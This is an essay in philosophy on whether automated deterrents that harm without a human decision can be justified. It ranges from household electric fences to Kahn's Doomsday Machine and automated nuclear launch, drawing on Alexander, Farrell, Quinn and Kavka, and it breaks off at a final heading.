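# Justifying State Deterrents That Act Without a Human Decision

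## Automated deterrents and the question of who bears their harm

An automated deterrent is a system meant to discourage an act by harming or stopping whoever does it, with no human decision between the trigger and the response. Examples range in scale from an electric fence around a house to a computer that would launch nuclear missiles when its sensors indicate an attack. Philosophers of punishment have defended devices like the fence, and nuclear strategists have argued about devices like the computer since at least 1960. The question is how far a defence of the fence also justifies the computer.

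In *The Doomsday Machine*, the legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander (1980) imagined a householder with an electric fence who receives a letter from a would-be intruder. The intruder writes that he will try to get in the first time the house is empty, that the shock will kill him, and that the owner will be to blame for his death if the current is still on. Alexander expected most readers to think the owner has no duty to turn it off. The intruder knows about the fence, has no right to enter, and can avoid all harm by staying away. Alexander also stipulated that the fence spares anyone who touches it in ignorance, by mistake or with a good excuse. A real fence shocks a lost child as readily as a burglar, but a careful owner can come fairly close to meeting this condition with a warning sign and an outer wall.

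Now suppose a state connects the missile computer and tells every rival government that it has done so. The leaders of a rival state are in roughly the same position as the intruder. They have been warned, they have no right to attack, and they are safe if they hold back. But if they attack, the missiles will also hit cities full of people who did not order the attack and could not have prevented it, including children, prisoners and opponents of the government. These people may well have heard the warning, but they could not have acted on it. Fallout may also drift into countries with no part in the dispute. So justifying the computer, unlike justifying the fence, requires justifying harm to all these other people. The guilt and foreknowledge of a few leaders do not obviously justify that harm.

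### Punishment, denial and third parties

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening harm in return, from deterrence by denial, which discourages it by making it likely to fail. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) credit the distinction to Glenn Snyder's book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). An electric fence does both, because the shock hurts the intruder and keeps him out. The missile computer deters only by punishment, because its launch does nothing to stop the warheads already on their way, while an automatic interceptor that shoots down incoming missiles deters only by denial.

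Whether an automated deterrent works by denial or by punishment affects who gets hurt. A denial system can target the attacking weapon itself, but a punishment system has to strike something the attacker values, and much of what a government values is people outside the government.

Daniel Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, coined the term "automated retaliation device" for a narrower class of machine, one that punishes a wrong and that nobody can switch off for a set period. The householder's fence doesn't qualify because the owner can cut the current at any time, which is why the intruder's letter makes sense as a demand. The missile computer would count if its builders had left themselves no way to switch it off during that period.

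A third party is anyone the device harms who did not knowingly commit the wrong its builder meant to deter. This includes citizens of a neutral country exposed to the fallout and citizens of the attacking state who took no part in the attack.

An automated deterrent activates by mistake when it responds to a wrong that has not occurred. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning up the chain of command. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, cites the episode as the standard example of how such systems can fail. If the signal had gone straight to a launch computer, the computer would have activated by mistake, and everyone it killed would have been a third party, including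 the American leadership, because nobody had committed the wrong. But a missile computer would kill third parties even if it worked perfectly.

### Degrees of human involvement

People use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Deterrents should be judged by what happens between the trigger and the harm.

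| Arrangement | After the trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | The system responds without any human decision | An electric fence while the owner is away |
| Supervised | The system responds unless a person stops it | The Altius attack drone as its maker, Anduril, markets it |
| Approved | The system waits for a person to order the response | The same drone as Anduril's chief executive described its use in 2023 |
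| Delegated | The system passes the authority to decide to another person | The Soviet Perimeter system, which would have passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker |

The Altius appears twice because the operator's role depends on policy as well as engineering. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators have still made the final decision on each target. Military writers describe an operator who approves as "in the loop" and one who supervises as "on the loop".

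The main American rule, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, differs in grouping supervised and automated systems together. Its 2023 version, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override.

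Supervised systems should arguably be treated separately from fully automated ones, since a supervisor may catch a mistaken activation if she has time and is willing to disbelieve the machine. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that computers can act too fast for anyone to correct them and that people tend to trust automated advice too much, so the next officer in Petrov's position might accept the alarm. A supervised system that responds in two seconds is automated for practical purposes because its supervisor has no time to intervene.

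The directive also leaves out some automated deterrents. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, it does not apply to mines or to systems for cyberspace operations, though both can deter and can act without a human decision. The American wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

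### Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine

The best-known automated deterrent is an imaginary one that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He asked readers to assume that the United States could build, for about $10 billion, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers bury the device, perhaps thousands of feet down, where no enemy can reach it, and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device.

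Kahn allowed that, coding errors aside, this machine would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack. The compendium *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces his list of six qualities a deterrent ought to have: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine does extremely well on the first few, and Kahn thought it maximised the chance of deterrence working. He rejected it because, if deterrence fails, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

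The objection to automatic killing is separate from the objection to the number of victims, as Kahn showed by considering the device without its computer. He said it would still be unacceptable under reliable human control, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to kill everyone. Restoring the human decision answers the first objection but leaves the number of victims unchanged.

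Kahn also considered a variant, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, in which the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and the computer would blow up the world at any violation. He observed that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side to have a machine. A householder with a fence does not face this problem, because he and the burglar live under the same trespass law, which neither of them wrote.

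Kahn described the Doomsday Machine to attack a way of thinking, not to propose that anyone build one. Air Force Magazine, which reprinted the passage in 2014, explains that by 1960 an orthodox view held nuclear war to be all-out, automatic and unstoppable, and that Kahn thought this absurd. Earlier in 1960, he had disputed in the same magazine the popular thesis that nuclear war was too annihilating to consider. The thesis was comforting and saved money, because anyone who believed it could skip most of the spending on defence. The Doomsday Machine took the same thesis to its conclusion. If certain mutual destruction is the best guarantee of peace, then a device that makes destruction perfectly certain should be the best thing to buy.

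Kahn wrote that he had once been wary of discussing the Doomsday Machine in case some colonel issued a formal requirement for one, and that he was surprised when everyone rejected it. Yet many of his contemporaries accepted what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which any failure of deterrence means that each side automatically destroys the other. Kahn found many of the same drawbacks in it, in milder form, and considered it dangerous because it no longer seemed bizarre.

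Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, recounts in a book excerpt published by WTTW that Stanley Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before revealing it, and a single American bomber, sent by a commander without the president's authority, sets it off. A secret device cannot deter, and it also lacks the one thing that made the householder's fence look fair, the intruder's knowledge of it.

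Alexander also borrowed the name "doomsday machine" for an imaginary satellite that destroys only people who knowingly commit crimes after being warned, though he conceded in a note that the term strictly means a device that destroys everyone. Real state deterrents lie somewhere between the two in whom they harm. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn warned against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation over an American quarrel with the Russians. He guessed that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world".

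### An argument in five premises

The contrast between the fence and the missile computer suggests the following argument.

1. A private device may be justified because it harms only forewarned wrongdoers.
2. State deterrents also harm third parties.
3. Warning wrongdoers does not justify harming third parties.
4. So state deterrents need another justification, and net social benefit is at least a necessary part of it. (A system has net social benefit if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, counted over everyone affected and compared with the best alternative.)
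5. Some automated military systems pass that test and others fail.

The fourth premise gives only a "necessary part" of a justification. A system must pass the test to be justified, but it could pass and still be wrong for some other reason.

Even the defence of private devices is in dispute. Alexander would let a device kill for a trivial offence, as long as the wrongdoer had adequate notice and no right to do what he did. Farrell calls that a "very odd view". He accepts that innocent people may protect themselves by making it riskier to attack them, but only if the harm inflicted is proportionate to the harm threatened. The philosopher Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes at length, denies that a warning justifies anything by itself. For example, warning you that I will assault you for saying something I believe to be false does not give me a right to assault you.

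Some state deterrents may also not harm third parties, such as an interceptor that destroys a missile over open sea. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Anthony Kenny describes people who condemn nuclear war on populations but defend keeping the weapons because they think some uses might be legitimate. They could have in mind a strike on a fleet far from land. Another objection is that citizens share responsibility for what their government does, so fewer of the people under the missiles are bystanders in a moral sense, though it is hard to see how this could apply to children.

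A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say that a warning can justify harm to third parties if it prevents a war that would have killer more of them. That reply already relies on something like the warning's net benefit. Farrell's principles permit threats only against offenders, though he concedes in a footnote that harming one innocent person to deter an attack on another might conceivably be right on other grounds. Alexander counts the question of what risks may fairly fall on morally innocent people among the hardest in social philosophy.

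Not everyone would agree that a state deterrent must produce a net benefit. Someone who thinks a government may put its own citizens first could defend a system that harms foreigners more than it benefits those citizens. Kenny's second group of nuclear defenders would object for a different reason. They hold that a state may keep the weapons even though using them would be wrong, so they see no need to justify the harm of using them. Automation makes that position difficult to hold. As Farrell points out, a person who makes an ordinary threat has two acts to justify, making it and carrying it out, whereas a person who installs an automated retaliation device has only one. Whoever switches on the missile computer has already done everything a human will do to bring about the deaths. Those who believe that innocent people have an absolute right not to be killed can accept that a net benefit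 is necessary, but they deny that any amount of it would be enough.

The claim that some military systems pass and others fail has critics on both sides. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls for a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, and a ban on a whole category rules out judging each system within it on its merits. On the other side, Schwartz and Horowitz note that some scholars have urged the United States to build an automated nuclear system of its own. These scholars argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond, and that guaranteed retaliation would discourage a first strike. Pessimists point to false alarms, hacking and how fast a machine's error could spread. Both camps care about the probability of nuclear war but disagree about whether automation raises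 or lowers it.

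## The argument for private devices that harm only forewarned wrongdoers

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Alexander examined the common belief that a criminal penalty should never exceed what the offender deserves. He thought that people use "punishment" for two different activities. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, while prevention stops people from violating rights. A preventive penalty is more like a locked door than like retribution, and a burglar can't complain that a lock is more than he deserves. Alexander used the electric fence and several other imaginary devices to try to show that preventive penalties don't have to be proportionate to what the offender deserves.

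### Hangings, moats and the satellite

He began with the hanging of pickpockets in Victorian England, neither knowing nor caring whether it really happened. Most people he asked thought it excessive, even if it deterred some thefts. He then imagined a satellite that detects every crime and the state of mind of everyone who commits one. The society that built it criminalizes only acts that clearly violate someone's moral rights, and everybody knows what the satellite does. It disintegrates an offender with a ray after establishing that he knew he was committing a crime, had no excuse or justification, was not under duress or in the heat of passion, and was neither too young nor too mentally disturbed to be responsible. Nobody can call off the ray, and it kills someone who deliberately overstays in a parking space just as it kills a murderer.

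Anyone who objects to hanging pickpockets would presumably object even more to this. Alexander tried to weaken the objection with household examples. In one, a burglar telephones a man to say that he will burgle his house that evening. The burglar asks him to leave the valuables in plain sight, because he has a bad heart and the strain of searching might kill him. The owner puts them on the top shelf of his closet, goes out, and comes home to find the burglar dead on the floor. In another, the owner of a castle gets a letter like the one about the fence, this time from a man who cannot swim, and leaves the moat full. Alexander expected few readers to think that either owner had inflicted an excessive punishment, and many to doubt that he had punished anyone at all.

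Alexander argued that the satellite has the same structure as the moat. In both cases, someone determined to violate another person's rights knows that something makes the attempt deadly for him, and it endangers nobody else. He wrote, "There is a trap, but it is only one for the wary." If the moat is not an excessive punishment, neither is the satellite's ray, and perhaps the judges who hanged pickpockets did nothing excessive either.

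Alexander considered the obvious differences between a moat and a gallows. The satellite never misses, whereas a Victorian thief had a fair chance of escape, but most people in his informal polls thought it would make no difference if the satellite caught only one offender in three. Because a moat drowns the burglar at once and a court takes months, Alexander also imagined replacing the moat with snakes whose venom takes a year to kill. His respondents again saw no moral difference.

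A more serious difference is that the moat protects the owner's property directly, by drowning the burglar before he reaches the silver, while hanging a pickpocket doesn't protect what he has already taken. Alexander answered with the example of a diamond that has a bomb inside it. A notice says that the bomb will blow up anyone who reads and understands the notice and still tries to steal the diamond without excuse or justification. The explosion would destroy the diamond along with the thief, so only the threat of it can protect the owner's property. Like the missile computer, then, the diamond deters purely by punishment. Alexander saw no valid complaint for the thief to make, because the owner is risking his own property when he accepts some chance of losing the diamond in an explosion to make theft less likely overall.

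He left open whether it matters that a judge chooses to impose a harsh sentence while the satellite acts by itself.

### A poor but fair gamble

Alexander replaced proportionality with two principles. The wrongful act principle requires that the person facing the harm have no right to do what triggers it, and the notice principle requires that he receive adequate warning. A device that satisfies both may inflict more harm than the wrongdoer deserves, and even more than is needed to prevent the wrong.

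Alexander illustrated this with a sheriff. Five hundred people are sunbathing on a small town's courthouse lawn, where they have no right to be. The sheriff could carry them off one by one with enormous effort, or spend most of the town's budget on deputies to do it. Alexander said the sheriff may instead put a machine gun on the courthouse roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start spraying the lawn in five minutes, and leave. Alexander also suggested that if the sheriff may set up the gun, he may conceivably fire it himself, and that the town council may then make death by machine gun the penalty for trespassing on the lawn. The sheriff acts for the town and not to protect his own property, but Alexander applied the same two principles to him as to the owner of the moat.

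Alexander argued that notice and wrongdoing are enough to make the harm just because justice includes respect for autonomy, which means letting competent adults give away, contract away or gamble away what they deserve. A man who stakes his savings on a horse and loses is worse off than he deserves to be, but he has suffered no injustice if the bet was fair. Alexander added that if the man could not end up with less than he deserves, he could hardly keep his winnings when he ended up with more. On this view, a preventive device turns wrongdoing into a gamble with terrible odds. The gamble is still fair, because the wrongdoer knows the stakes and had no right to play, so whatever he loses by it is just.

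Alexander admitted that this leaves much unsettled. He did not decide how accurate the wrongdoer's estimate of the odds has to be, or whether someone who hears a warning and disbelieves it has had notice. He was also uneasy about people who violate rights in the sincere belief that they are doing right, such as conscientious objectors or ordinary soldiers on the wrong side of a war. The two principles would permit harming them even though they may deserve no punishment, but Alexander wondered whether everyone else ought to bear some of the burden of their moral mistake. He was also not sure what limits, if any, apply to the gambles one may present to a wrongdoer. He was reasonably sure only that the wrongdoer's loss counts for much less because the wrongdoer chose to risk it.

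### A device that never errs

All of these examples assume, as Alexander did about the fence, that the device harms nobody who acts in ignorance, by mistake, or with an excuse or justification. No real moat or crocodile meets this condition. A spring gun fires on firefighters as well as burglars, and courts have held owners liable for setting them. The courthouse gun, at least as Alexander describes it, doesn't meet the condition either, because it sprays the lawn and will hit a sunbather who slept through the sheriff's announcement or twisted an ankle while leaving.

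Alexander argued that the fallibility of ordinary courts cannot explain why penalties should match the gravity of the crime, because courts are just as likely to convict the wrong person of petty theft as of murder. He thought the risk of error would be no greater a concern even if petty theft carried the death penalty and murder did not.

This seems wrong. Suppose a lethal device kills one innocent person for every hundred guilty ones. If it protects children from murderers, someone could at least argue that the lives it saves outweigh the life it takes by mistake, but nobody could argue that protecting bicycles outweighs that life. So unless the devices never make mistakes, even someone who doesn't care what wrongdoers deserve has a reason to reserve the most severe devices for the gravest wrongs. By giving the satellite perfect knowledge, the example removes one of the main reasons for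 wanting proportionality.

### Arguments from self-protection

If the device is perfect, though, it can be defended in ways that rely less on gambling. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right to Punish*, started from people's right to protect themselves. He opens the paper, reprinted online as *The right to threaten and the right to punish* (2012), with the problem of where a community gets its authority to punish. On his account, adult criminals are not the community's children, and it is not responsible for improving their characters. In any other setting, locking them up or taking their property would violate their rights.

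Quinn's answer was that punishment is fundamentally a practice of making threats in self-protection. To threaten someone, in his sense, is to create a real risk that he will suffer some harm if he does a certain thing, and to warn him of that risk in order to deter him. A mechanical device makes the purest form of such a threat. *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* (Cogley 2017) describes the "auto-retaliators" Quinn imagined, which identify and punish lawbreakers without further human help. Quinn argued that people would have a right to protect themselves with such machines, that setting them up is morally equivalent to setting up a system of punishment, and that people therefore have a right to punish. He justified punishment by the permissibility of the threat, which reverses the order one might expect. Punishing a criminal doesn't violate his rights, on this view,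 because subjecting him to the threat never did.

Farrell and Cogley both reject Quinn's inference from machines to prisons because a judge still has a choice to make after the crime. But Quinn's claim about the machines could be true even if that inference fails, and that claim is the one that matters for a private device.

Farrell stated that claim more exactly. He began with ordinary self-defence. If a person's wrongful conduct forces someone else to choose between harming him and being harmed, she may harm him, roughly in proportion to the harm she would otherwise suffer. This does not cover a device, because nobody has done anything wrong when she installs it. Farrell therefore added a further principle, P3, under which a person may use an automated retaliation device if her only alternative is to remain at greater risk of unjust harm, at least if what the device does to wrongdoers stays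 within certain limits.

The defence of P3 depends on a difference between two kinds of probability. An innocent person's chance of being attacked is absolute, meaning that she cannot escape it by behaving well, whereas the chance that the device harms an attacker is conditional on his attacking. Some invented figures show how a device might change each probability.

| Chance over one year | Without the device | With the device |
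|---|---|---|
| The owner suffers an attack | 10% | 4% |
| A person suffers harm if he attacks her | 5% | 90% |
| A person suffers harm if he does not attack her | 0% | 0% |

Installing the device harms nobody and lowers the owner's risk of being attacked from 10% to 4%, but the chance that someone attacks her and suffers for it rises from 0.5% (5% of 10%) to 3.6% (90% of 4%). Farrell replies on the owner's behalf that attackers had no right to attack, so making attacks more dangerous takes away nothing they were entitled to. Each of them can also keep his risk at zero by leaving her alone. This defence would not be enough if the last row of the table contained anything but zeros, because the device would then be shifting risk onto people who had done nothing wrong. Farrell called the defence sketchy and said that it faced difficulties he had no room to pursue.

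An old objection to deterrence, which Farrell traces to Kant, is that hurting one person to frighten others uses him as a mere means. Quinn took this objection seriously and denied that the right of self-protection could justify punishing an aggressor solely because it would deter others. His machines seem to avoid this problem because their builders hope that nobody will ever trigger them. Cogley reports that, in Quinn's view, the builders foresee any harm the machines do but do not intend it. That description is a little strained for the exploding diamond, whose owner presumably chose a bomb for its ability to kill.

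Michael Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, argued that Quinn had conceded too much. He held that the right of self-protection on which Quinn relied can also justify punishing a person as a means of deterring others, and that other people, including state officials, may do this to vindicate the potential victims' right to protection. If Otsuka is right, a device is no less permissible than Quinn thought, but it loses one of its apparent advantages over a human punisher, since neither needs to avoid using the wrongdoer as a means. Otsuka's argument concerns the punishment of aggressors, and even if it succeeds, it does not support using an innocent person in the same way.

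### Whether a warning justifies the harm

Goldman's objection that a warning justifies nothing by itself is aimed at the notice principle. Alexander replied in a note that the threatened assault in Goldman's example violates the wrongful act principle, because people have a right to say things that someone else believes to be false. This is a fair answer to the example, but in the same passage Goldman also mentions a society that warns thieves it will cut off their hands. The thieves have no right to steal and they know the penalty, so the case satisfies both of Alexander's principles, yet most people would still find the penalty unjust. Alexander's only response to this was that Goldman had asserted the relevance of proportionality without proving it, and had not considered examples like the moat.

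Alexander also pointed to a dilemma in Goldman's position. Goldman accepted that proportionate punishments may deter too little crime, in which case a society must either violate criminals' rights or give victims less protection than they are entitled to. Alexander thought his two principles would remove this dilemma, and they would if they were true, but that isn't evidence that they are true.

The disagreement is therefore about how far the moat example supports the argument. In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz (2022) restate Alexander's argument using property hidden on a mountain top or in a cave with wild animals. If an owner may hide property there, the argument goes, he may also guard it with a spring gun, provided he tells thieves about the gun. They point out that nobody has to warn thieves before hiding jewels on a mountain. If the spring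 gun is permissible because it resembles the mountain, it is hard to see why it should need a warning. They think Alexander picked the wrong justification. In their view, the whole plan, meaning the threat together with its execution, can justify the extra force if it is proportionate to the interest it protects. They doubt that anyone could legitimately threaten a nuclear strike to keep a trespasser off a lawn, however clear the warning.

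The gambling analogy also overlooks a distinction that Carlos Nino drew in *A Consensual Theory of Punishment* between consenting to run a risk and consenting to suffer the harm. A man who volunteers for the army accepts a risk of dying in battle, but his acceptance does not morally justify anyone in killing him. Similarly, a thief who knows about the bomb has accepted a risk of being blown up, but this leaves open whether the owner was entitled to blow him up. Nino thought that an offender consents to losing his legal immunity from punishment, a consequence that a legislature can attach to a crime more easily than a householder can by putting up a sign.

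Alexander returned to the subject in *Consent, punishment, and proportionality* (1986), and Nino's reply, *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, deals directly with the devices. One of Alexander's examples was now a penny that its owner has put in a cave surrounded by sharks. Nino argued that the owner does not cause the thief's death. He relied on a rule from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) that the search for a result's cause stops at the closest voluntary act, which here is the thief's attempt to take the penny. Nino compared the thief to someone who falls while climbing to Nino's ninth-floor balcony to steal a flowerpot. But if a man tries to punch Nino and Nino wounds him with a knife, the last voluntary act is Nino's, and Nino has to justify the wound.

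Nino agreed with Alexander about private devices, though he applied a stricter test to anything a state builds. He thought a liberal state has no reason to stop a person from knowingly harming himself on someone else's device if he has no right to do what he is doing and no one else's interests are involved. This rule also explains why the burglar with the weak heart seems so plainly responsible for his own death.

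But the rule works only if the thief knows about the danger. Finkelstein and Katz mention a man who secretly poisons his wife's tea. She drinks it voluntarily after he acts, yet he has killed her. Presumably the thief's case differs because he knew about the sharks. Nino's argument therefore depends on something like Alexander's notice principle. It also leaves Goldman's question unanswered, because a thief can cause his own death while the owner is still at fault for making a petty theft fatal.

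### If severity must be limited

*A Puzzle About Proportionality* (2019) develops that last point into an argument against Alexander. An owner may attach a penalty to stealing his watch because he has a right to the watch. If he had no right at stake, he would have no authority to threaten anyone, which is why the wrongful act principle is true. But rights differ in strength, and a right to a watch is much weaker than a right to life. If the owner's authority to threaten comes from his right, a weaker right should give him less authority. A warning cannot remove this limit, just as it cannot justify threatening people for things they have a right to do. This reply is strong because it starts from a principle that Alexander accepts.

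Anyone who replies this way still has to explain why the owner may hide his valuables somewhere deadly. The article's answer is that an owner who throws his watch into a tank already full of sharks has not made anything more dangerous, since diving into that tank was always likely to be fatal. If he puts sharks into a tank where his watch is already lying, he has made diving in more dangerous, and the added danger must be proportionate to the right he is protecting. The distinction is admittedly fine, since it implies that a man who installs a machine gun in his house must meet a proportionality test that he could avoid by building the house around an existing machine gun. But Alexander's argument fails if there is any morally relevant distinction here, even a fine one.

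Cogley draws a similar line in reply to David Boonin, a critic of all punishment. Boonin used the example of a shark-filled moat around some rose bushes to argue that anyone who justifies punishment by appeal to self-defence must accept the death penalty for stealing roses. Cogley answers that building the moat creates a new hazard, while moving the roses to an island where sharks already live takes advantage of an existing one. But he allows that someone who holds the self-defence view could accept the moat, as long as she denies that the owner may push a thief into it. On that view, proportionality limits what people may do to a thief while they still have a choice, and it might not apply to a device. Farrell is stricter and applies the limit to the device itself.

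Farrell's limit is the one that governs direct self-defence, where the seriousness of what a person may do depends on the seriousness of what the attacker is trying to do to her. Because it compares the device's harm with the threatened harm and doesn't depend on the wrongdoer's character or desert, it doesn't bring back the retributive limit that Alexander wanted to keep out of prevention. Farrell says he follows Quinn in rejecting Alexander's uniform penalty of death. The devices Farrell and Quinn have in mind can be set to different penalties for different offences.

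Alexander objected that any limit of this kind would forbid even minor harms when the wrong is more minor still, and so would rule out the spikes at parking lot exits. But Farrell requires only rough proportion in self-defence, which could probably permit a burst tyre. Alexander also objected that a limit leaves people powerless against wrongdoers so determined that no proportionate harm will stop them. This is true, and defenders of proportionality have to accept it. Cogley imagines a case where a $500 fine deters almost every arsonist and only death or intense torture would deter the rest. He rules out the torture and concludes that the state may impose no more than the fine.

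Under Farrell's limit on severity, the householder may still hide his valuables on a high shelf and run enough current through his fence to hurt an intruder without killing him. But neither he nor the sheriff may kill to protect a diamond or a lawn. The satellite could not be used to kill a driver for overparking, though it might still be permissible to use it to kill a murderer. Notice remains necessary, as Goldman agreed it normally is, but it no longer justifies a penalty that would otherwise be too severe.

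That is a much smaller permission than the one Alexander claimed, but it still goes beyond ordinary self-defence. Farrell imagined two people alone on a desert island, one of whom can deter the other from murdering him only by installing a device that will kill the other if he tries. Farrell thought that the potential victim may install it. The device is justified by its effect on the other man's decision, whether or not the killing will protect anyone when it happens. The device may therefore kill an attacker whose attempt has already failed. Direct self-defence would not permit that killing, because there is no longer an attack to stop.

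## Whether it matters that no human decides at the moment of harm

The device on Farrell's desert island will kill the attacker after his attempt has failed, even if he has a complete change of heart and his intended victim gets conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. If she had relied on an ordinary threat to kill him, she would now have to decide whether to carry it out. Farrell thinks she could not justify doing so, at least without appealing to what the man deserves, because killing him would protect nobody.

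### One act or two

This is why Farrell holds that a device requires justifying one act, installing it, while a threat requires justifying two, making it and carrying it out. Someone who installs a device has no later decision to make about retaliation. Even a sincere threat does not ensure retaliation, so if it fails, the person who made it must decide whether to carry it out.

Farrell argued against the view, which he found in both Alexander and Quinn, that whenever a device would be justified, enforcing a threat would be justified too. He called this the direct entailment view. Its defenders need a principle under which anyone who justifiably makes a threat may also carry it out. Farrell thought the permission to carry out the threat was ad hoc. The case for the device is that people may take steps to protect themselves, and this supports enforcing a threat only when enforcement protects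 someone.

Often it does. In another of Farrell's cases, the victim has threatened an attacker with two years' imprisonment, roughly what it would take to deter him from attacking again. Without the threat, she could have justified only six months. He attacks her anyway, and if she now lets him off lightly, her later threats will be less credible. The attacker might object that he is not responsible for the risk to her credibility, since she created it by making the threat. Farrell replies that someone who was never entitled to enforce her threats could not deter anybody for long, so she may treat making and enforcing them as parts of one strategy for protecting the innocent. Enforcement is still a separate act, but her need to be believed in future can justify it.

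A government that has just suffered an all-out nuclear attack may have no such need, because it may have few people left to protect and no further threats to make. Most of the people it would kill had no part in the attack. So Farrell's reasoning would not permit the launch, even if it permitted the threat.

The woman on the island may do with a machine what she may not do by hand because she makes the two decisions with different information. When she installs the device, she knows that a man is likely to try to murder her, and the chance that he will attack, fail and repent is presumably small. By the time she has him at her mercy, she knows that he has repented. Farrell also assumed, for simplicity, that people turn to devices only when ordinary threats are unavailable, for instance because they wouldn't work. If the woman could have fitted an off switch without weakening the deterrent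 but didn't, she can't excuse the reformed man's death by saying that she had no way to stop the device.

### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka had already described a case with an even sharper conflict between making a threat and carrying it out. A nation believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. It can't rely on a bluff, because the rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage, so it has to actually intend to retaliate. But the nation also knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

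Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave four conditions for it:

1. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The harms on both sides are very large, and the threatened harm is about as great as the harm of the offence, or smaller.
4. If the offence occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

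Kavka changed the third condition when he revised the paper for his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). It now requires that a utilitarian calculation based on both the probability and the amount of harm substantially favour having the intention.

Suppose N has a 10% chance of suffering an attack that would kill 50 million people. A sincere threat to kill 50 million in return would cut that chance to 1%. The threat lowers the expected number of deaths from 5 million to 1 million (1% of 100 million), so N has a very strong reason to form the intention to retaliate. But if the attack comes, retaliating would raise the death toll from 50 million to 100 million and prevent nothing. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

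This contradicts a principle that Kavka found, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle is plausible even for conditional intentions. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and who doesn't do it only because the neighbour never insults him again, is nearly as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unusual because a person forms it to avoid ever having to act on it. Judging the intention only by the intended act, as the principle does, leaves out its main effect, which is on what someone else does.

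Some opponents of nuclear weapons do not rely on the principle. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, Jeff McMahan calls the charge of wrongful intention the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence and rejects it, though he thinks other kinds of argument against deterrence are strong. Kavka expected few real cases to meet his conditions, since bluffing usually has a fair chance of working.

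If N's leaders are rational and good, they can't simply decide to intend the retaliation, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. Kavka thought they might have to corrupt themselves deliberately, for example through re-education that made them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Or they could hand the retaliation to someone already vengeful, or to a machine.

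One attraction of the machine is that nobody has to become willing to massacre civilians. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, discussed the officers in missile fields and submarines who have formed the intention to retaliate, if American deterrence fits Kavka's description. On that assumption, he wrote, they protect their country in the best way possible, but they are also ready to kill vast numbers of people purely for vengeance, mostly people who obey the enemy government out of fear. Lewis doubted that actual American deterrence was like this at all. But if it were, replacing the officers with a computer would at least spare them from becoming what he called "fiends in human shape".

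Lewis listed making retaliation automatic among the ways to deter without forming the paradoxical intention. Automation removes the paradox because it leaves no later act that could be wrong while the earlier one was right, but the retaliation would still kill people, and someone would still be responsible for their deaths. Kavka distinguished deliberately risking killing, as when a driver speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking deliberately killing, as when a mild-mannered youth joins a violent gang. A leader who corrupts herself so that she becomes willing to retaliate is, like the youth, risking deliberately killing. The builder of a launch computer resembles the driver in that he will never make a later decision to kill anyone. However, he has programmed the computer to destroy cities if the enemy attacks, while the driver isn't trying to hit pedestrians.

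So automation moves the wrong, if there is one, to the moment of building. In the example, the builder has to justify a 1% chance of killing 50 million people, plus whatever chance there is of a mistaken activation. A consequentialist may accept this if the chance of war falls far enough. The risk should trouble an absolutist, who thinks deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong. Kavka hoped to accommodate absolutists by confining his argument to acts that carry only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. A leader who sincerely intends to retaliate might still refuse at the last moment. The builder has no such opportunity, so if the enemy attacks, he will have committed a massacre by building the device.

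### Whether it can be right to follow through

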